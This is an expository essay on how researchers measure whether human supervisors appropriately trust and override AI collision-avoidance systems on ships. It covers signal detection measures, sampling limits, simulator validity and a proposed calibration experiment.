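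A higher trust score alone doesn't show that trust is better calibrated. If users already overestimate the software, a new display that raises their trust makes calibration worse. Better situation awareness is more useful evidence, but a supervisor can understand the traffic fully and still not know how often the software misreads similar traffic. People who agree with the system more often may also be accepting more of its wrong advice along with the right.

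Among the ship experiments, the desktop task with the Caskade aid came closest to a test of calibration. In difficult encounters, the aid was right less often and participants accepted its advice less often. But they could see that those encounters were difficult, so they may have been reacting to the traffic rather than to the aid's record. To tell which, the researchers would have had to vary the aid's reliability while keeping the difficulty the same.

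### How researchers measure trust

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers from many fields. About 40% measured trust by asking people, 26% by observing what they did, and 20% in both ways. The rest were theoretical. A third of the studies measured trust only once, so they couldn't show how trust changed as people got to know the system.

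Questionnaire scores, such as the Norwegian students' ratings, are hard to compare with a system's actual reliability. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking only whether trust rises when reliability rises. However, Mehrotra and colleagues point out that trust can rise with reliability and still be far too low, for example if people distrust a nearly perfect system and distrust a perfect one slightly less.

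Behaviour is easier to compare with reliability, but it has causes other than trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, such as by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. On a ship, that count would also be affected by supervisors who trusted the plan but took over to start the same manoeuvre sooner.

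Ship researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that most of those measuring trust asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, a Belgian survey, is a recent example. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions go together and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.9 for its trust questionnaire in both scenarios, but only about 0.6 for its explanation questionnaire.

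A high alpha doesn't show that trust scores change with the assistant's reliability, and the survey couldn't test this because the assistant was never wrong. The similar trust scores in the two scenarios (*p* = 0.94 for the difference) could mean that respondents noticed the assistant was equally reliable in both. They could also mean that respondents were reporting a general attitude to technology and would have given the same answers about a worse assistant.

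An experimenter could ask supervisors more directly, "In how many of 100 encounters like this one would the system's plan be acceptable?" and compare their answers with the system's actual record in each kind of traffic. Supervisors who answered 95 for open water and 90 for the fishing fleet would be slightly too pessimistic about open water and much too optimistic about the fleet.

### Discrimination and the tendency to intervene

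Trust is only part of what determines whether supervisors make good decisions, because they also judge each plan on its merits. Signal detection theory helps to describe those decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human oversight of AI in general. The measure of discrimination used earlier, *d′*, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of bad plans stopped (the hit rate) and *F* is the share of good plans interrupted (the false-alarm rate). The same two *z* values give the criterion, *c*, which describes bias:

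$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The criterion is negative for a supervisor who tends to intervene, positive for one who tends to hold back and zero for one with neither tendency. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of correct decisions all depend on both discrimination and bias.

Candidate 1 in the 56 runs took over from all four bad plans and three of the four good ones. The raw hit rate of 1 is a problem because *z*(1) is infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of takeovers and 1 to the number of plans of each kind:

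$$H = \frac{4 + 0.5}{4 + 1} = 0.9, \qquad F = \frac{3 + 0.5}{4 + 1} = 0.7$$

The corresponding *z* values are 1.28 and 0.52, so *d′* is about 0.76 and *c* about −0.90. The candidate had some ability to tell bad plans from good ones but tended strongly to take over.

Displays can change bias without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their *c* was 0.19 lower than in the group without AI, or 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups.

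In that experiment, *d′* measured how well people recognised themes, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, so the numbers don't apply to supervision. But a researcher who reported only accuracy would have concluded that the AI made no difference.

Both measures have weaknesses. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, *d′* is independent of bias only if the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad plans, and yes-or-no decisions alone can't show whether it is. Takeovers also depend on both the supervisor's judgement and their ability to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection but separates it from intervention, which also requires the opportunity and ability to change what the system does. A supervisor who recognises a bad plan but can't think of a better manoeuvre in time would count as having missed it.

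### How ready to intervene a supervisor should be

A strong tendency to intervene isn't necessarily a fault. The best level of bias depends on how common bad plans are and how much each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which for a ship's supervisor becomes

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{good plan})}{P(\text{bad plan})} \times \frac{V_{\text{leave}} + C_{\text{interrupt}}}{V_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

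Here *V* is the value of a correct decision and *C* is the loss from a mistake. The supervisor should take over when what they see is at least β\* times as likely with a bad plan as with a good one. Under the earlier assumptions, the best *c* is ln(β\*)/*d′*.

Suppose that deciding correctly matters 20 times as much for a bad plan as for a good one, and that a supervisor has a *d′* of 1.5 everywhere. The best behaviour is very different in the two kinds of traffic:

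| Traffic | Bad plans | Best *c* | Bad plans stopped | Good plans interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1% | +1.07 | 38% | 3% |
| Fishing fleet | 30% | −1.43 | 99% | 75% |

A supervisor with calibrated trust can be equally good at telling sound plans from unsound ones (*d′*) in two places, but will change their threshold for intervening (*c*) if the system is less reliable in one of them. A display that helps people judge plans should raise *d′*, while one that helps them calibrate their trust should make *c* follow the system's reliability. Experimenters who don't vary reliability can measure the first effect but not the second.

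Stopping only 38% of bad plans would be terrible if those plans led to collisions. If errors on bad plans mattered 1,000 times as much as errors on good ones, the best *c* in open water would be about −1.5, and the supervisor should interrupt most good plans too. Candidate 1's scores imply a threshold of about 0.5, which would be ideal in an experiment where half the plans were bad and errors on bad plans mattered twice as much. With one bad plan in 100, it would be ideal only if those errors mattered about 200 times as much. Researchers therefore need to state how much each kind of error matters before they call a supervisor too eager to intervene or too trusting.

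The same reasoning applies to Gegoff and colleagues' finding that people with the fuller display accepted more wrong advice from the more reliable aid. Some of this apparent complacency may have been good calibration, since doubting a reliable aid helps less often.

### Consistency on equivalent cases

Consistent reliance means making the same decision on equivalent cases, whether or not that decision is right. An operator who always takes over is perfectly consistent, while one who takes over on 70% of plans of a certain kind will make the same decision on two such plans only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

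An experimenter has to show each supervisor equivalent encounters more than once to measure consistency. The seven Norwegian students went through each scenario only once, so their results show how much they differed from each other but not how consistent each student was. A student who took over in a given scenario might not have done so on another day.

Consistent and inconsistent errors call for different remedies. A supervisor who misjudges the same kind of plan every time probably misunderstands something that training or a clearer label could correct. If their decisions on such plans vary, they may be short of time or overlooking part of the display.

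To keep a supervisor from recognising a repeated encounter in open water, experimenters can rotate the whole encounter, so that a northbound ship heads east, and change the ships' names. Every relative bearing and distance stays the same. Mirroring a crossing, as experimenters in other fields might do, would move the other ship from starboard to port and change which ship has to give way.

### Too few critical encounters

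With four bad plans per person, a hit rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A single decision therefore has a large effect on the scores. This table shows three supervisors who all stopped four bad plans out of four:

| Good plans interrupted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | −1.28 |

Whether a supervisor falls in the top or middle row may depend on whether they happened to look at the right ship in time. The correction for extreme rates adds another error. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated thousands of experiments and found that this correction makes *d′* too low on average. The error was larger when there were few trials and when people strongly favored one response. The smallest simulated experiments had 20 trials, while each Norwegian student had eight.

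Pooling the results of several people helps. With 28 runs and a hit rate of 0.7, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{28}} \approx 0.17$$

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula assumes 28 independent decisions, while seven people making four decisions each will tend to repeat their habits. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error grows from 0.17 to about 0.23.

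The 28 runs also include only four bad plans, each judged seven times. Recruiting 100 more students would give a precise hit rate for those four plans but little evidence of how well students would detect a fifth bad plan. This limitation is serious because accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 1 across the eight scenarios, so the choice of encounters had a large effect on the results.

### When bad plans are rare

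Suppose supervisors take over on 70% of bad plans and 30% of good ones, a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7. In an experiment where half the plans are bad, 70% of their takeovers are needed. If only 1 plan in 100 is bad, then in 10,000 encounters they will stop 70 of the 100 bad plans and interrupt 2,970 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 70 of their 3,040 takeovers, about 2%, are needed.

For half of the takeovers to be needed, specificity would have to be about 99.3%. To be 95% confident that it was that high, an experimenter would have to show supervisors about 420 good plans and see no takeovers, and the Norwegian experiment had 28 good plans in total.

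Real supervisors would respond to so many pointless takeovers by intervening less, and they would be right to, because the best *c* rises as bad plans become rarer. Researchers therefore can't predict what will happen at sea simply by taking the sensitivity and specificity from an experiment with many bad plans and applying them to a real system with a low error rate.

### Who decides the right answer

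These calculations also require knowing which plans are bad. Zhang and colleagues note that COLREGs terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, so two competent captains can reasonably disagree about the same plan.

Requiring the experts to be unanimous, as the Norwegian researchers did, can exclude many encounters. If three experts each give the standard answer 90% of the time, independently of each other, they will all agree on only 73% of encounters, and the experimenter will discard the rest. Supervisors will probably look better in the encounters that are kept than they would in ordinary traffic.

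Experts can agree and still be wrong. Five of the seven Norwegian students took over from a plan that the experts considered acceptable. If the experts were wrong about that one plan, the whole group's accuracy would be five percentage points higher.

Experimenters could keep the encounters that experts disagree about and analyse them separately. They can't score a takeover in these encounters as right or wrong, but they can check whether supervisors are less confident than usual, as they should be. It would also help to have experts judge some of the plans in real time, without a replay. Supervisors who do as well as experts under the same conditions have done as well as one can reasonably expect, even if they don't always match the answer key.

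### From the simulator to the sea

Participants know that a collision in a simulator won't hurt anyone. Of the studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 78% gave participants something to lose, usually points or part of a bonus. Only one study involved a physically risky task, dismantling vehicle batteries. Miller accepts points and bonuses as a reasonable stand-in for low stakes but warns against using them to draw conclusions about high-stakes decisions.

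A simulator setting can lead participants to trust a system too little or too much. They may expect an experiment about supervision to include failures, and so be more suspicious than on an ordinary watch. But in simulator training described by Zhang and colleagues, many participants went on trusting compromised systems, even though most, including 82.5% of the cadets, said they had only slight trust in the systems. One reason was that instructors had set up the simulator, and trainees rarely questioned the set-up.

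Many participants differ from the people who will do the job. About two-thirds of the studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review used non-experts, and several of the maritime experiments used students. Experience may affect discrimination (*d′*) and bias (*c*) differently. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the puzzles had a higher *d′* but a similar *c*. If the same is true of ships' officers, tests on students will underestimate how well officers recognise bad plans but may be reasonably accurate about how readily they intervene.

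Short sessions are another problem, because supervisors will form trust over months. Some participants in the puzzle experiment became more inclined to say yes between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles, in a session that typically lasted 35 minutes. Nobody knows how far such a shift would go over a year of watches.

Simulator studies are probably more reliable for comparing two displays than for predicting how often supervisors will catch bad plans at sea. Boredom and the absence of danger affect supervisors using either display, so they should distort the comparison less. The comparison could still be misleading if one display appeals to supervisors mainly because it is new.

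### Why researchers still need simulators

Studying supervisors at sea would solve some of these problems but create worse ones. If 1 plan in 100 is bad, researchers would have to follow about 2,800 encounters to see 28 bad plans. Each bad plan would occur in different traffic, so researchers couldn't compare how two supervisors handled the same one. They also couldn't send a crewed ship towards another vessel to test whether the supervisor noticed. In a simulator, they can stage that failure, repeat it for every supervisor and change one feature of the display at a time.

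Planted failures are also the only practical way to vary reliability on purpose. Miller argues that field studies can't establish whether an explanation improves calibration unless researchers can manipulate how trustworthy the system is. A field study could use natural changes in reliability, such as fog that degrades a camera, but fog also makes the supervisor's job harder.

Few trials so far have used real vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a live trial in which five people overrode an autonomous vessel while imagining that they were responsible for ten ferries. The researchers interviewed them about awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the interface. A trial like that can reveal a confusing button, but five people are too few for a useful estimate of *d′* or *c*.

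Simulator studies are also useful for ruling out displays. A display that doesn't help alert, motivated officers who expect trouble is unlikely to help a bored officer on a night watch.

### A study that could test calibration

The study could use a collision avoidance system that depends partly on a camera. When the camera works, 90% of the system's plans are good. When the camera fails, the system misses more small boats, and only 60% of its plans are good. One version of the display shows whether the camera is working, and the other doesn't. Both show the planned route, and supervisors have their own radar and view of the water, so they can find the missed boats themselves. The traffic is equally difficult whether or not the camera works, so supervisors can't use its difficulty to judge the system's reliability.

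Forty licensed officers would each judge 160 plans:

| Display | Camera working | Camera failed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera status shown | 36 good, 4 bad | 24 good, 16 bad |
| Camera status hidden | 36 good, 4 bad | 24 good, 16 bad |

At three minutes per plan, this takes eight hours, which the researchers could spread over four sessions in a month. The officers would first do practice runs with feedback to learn how often the system errs with and without its camera. In the test, they would get no feedback but would earn a bonus that depended on their decisions. The researchers would announce in advance how much each kind of mistake would reduce the bonus, which would let them calculate the best *c* for each camera state.

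Each officer would rate every plan on a six-point scale from "certainly good" to "certainly bad", and could then let the plan run, start it immediately, choose an alternative or steer by hand. The rating separates officers' judgement of a plan from their ability to find a better manoeuvre. Hautus recommends ratings because they reduce the need to correct extreme rates, and they also let researchers test the assumptions behind *d′*.

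In some extra runs, the officers would decide before seeing the plan whether to check it or let it run while they earned points on another ship. Miller recommends withholding the system's output in this way because people who can see the output may judge it instead of deciding how far to trust the system. At the end of each session, the officers would estimate how many plans out of 100 were good when the camera was working and how many were good when it had failed.

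If showing the camera's status improves calibration, *c* should fall when the camera fails, and fall further than it does when the status is hidden. The officers' estimates and their willingness to leave plans unchecked should change in the same direction. If the officers intervene less with the status display whether or not the camera works, the display has only reassured them. If *d′* rises but *c* doesn't change with the camera's state, the officers have become better at judging plans without calibrating their trust.

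Runs with a bad plan and a working camera deserve a separate analysis, because a message that all sensors are working could make supervisors less careful. Each display would have 160 such runs, enough to estimate a hit rate of 0.7 to within about 0.07, or 0.10 if decisions by the same officer are correlated at 0.3. The study could therefore detect a large loss of vigilance but might miss a small one.

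To measure consistency, the researchers would repeat some encounters in a later session, rotated and with different ship names. They should use as many different bad plans as possible and analyse the results with a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between officers and between encounters. Zhang and colleagues call for analyses of this kind, registered in advance so that researchers can't choose the method after seeing the results.

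Even at ten per cent, bad plans would be far more common than on a real ship. A second part of the study would therefore put the same officers through several long watches in which every plan was good until a single bad one near the end. Because each officer can be surprised only once, 20 officers per display would give a margin of error of about 0.20, and this part could detect only a large difference between the displays.

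The main part alone would take 320 hours of simulator time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the choice regulators face between simple checklists that may not work and tests that take a lot of resources. A checklist could confirm that the display shows the camera's status, but not that supervisors rely on the system less when the camera fails.

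Part of the test could later take place on the water. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* (2025) describes running a collision avoidance system on a real vessel against simulated traffic, which avoids endangering the crew. Researchers could add a supervisor ashore and include the same missed boats in the simulated traffic. The supervisor would then deal with a real ship's delays and handling, but any boat the ship hit would be simulated.
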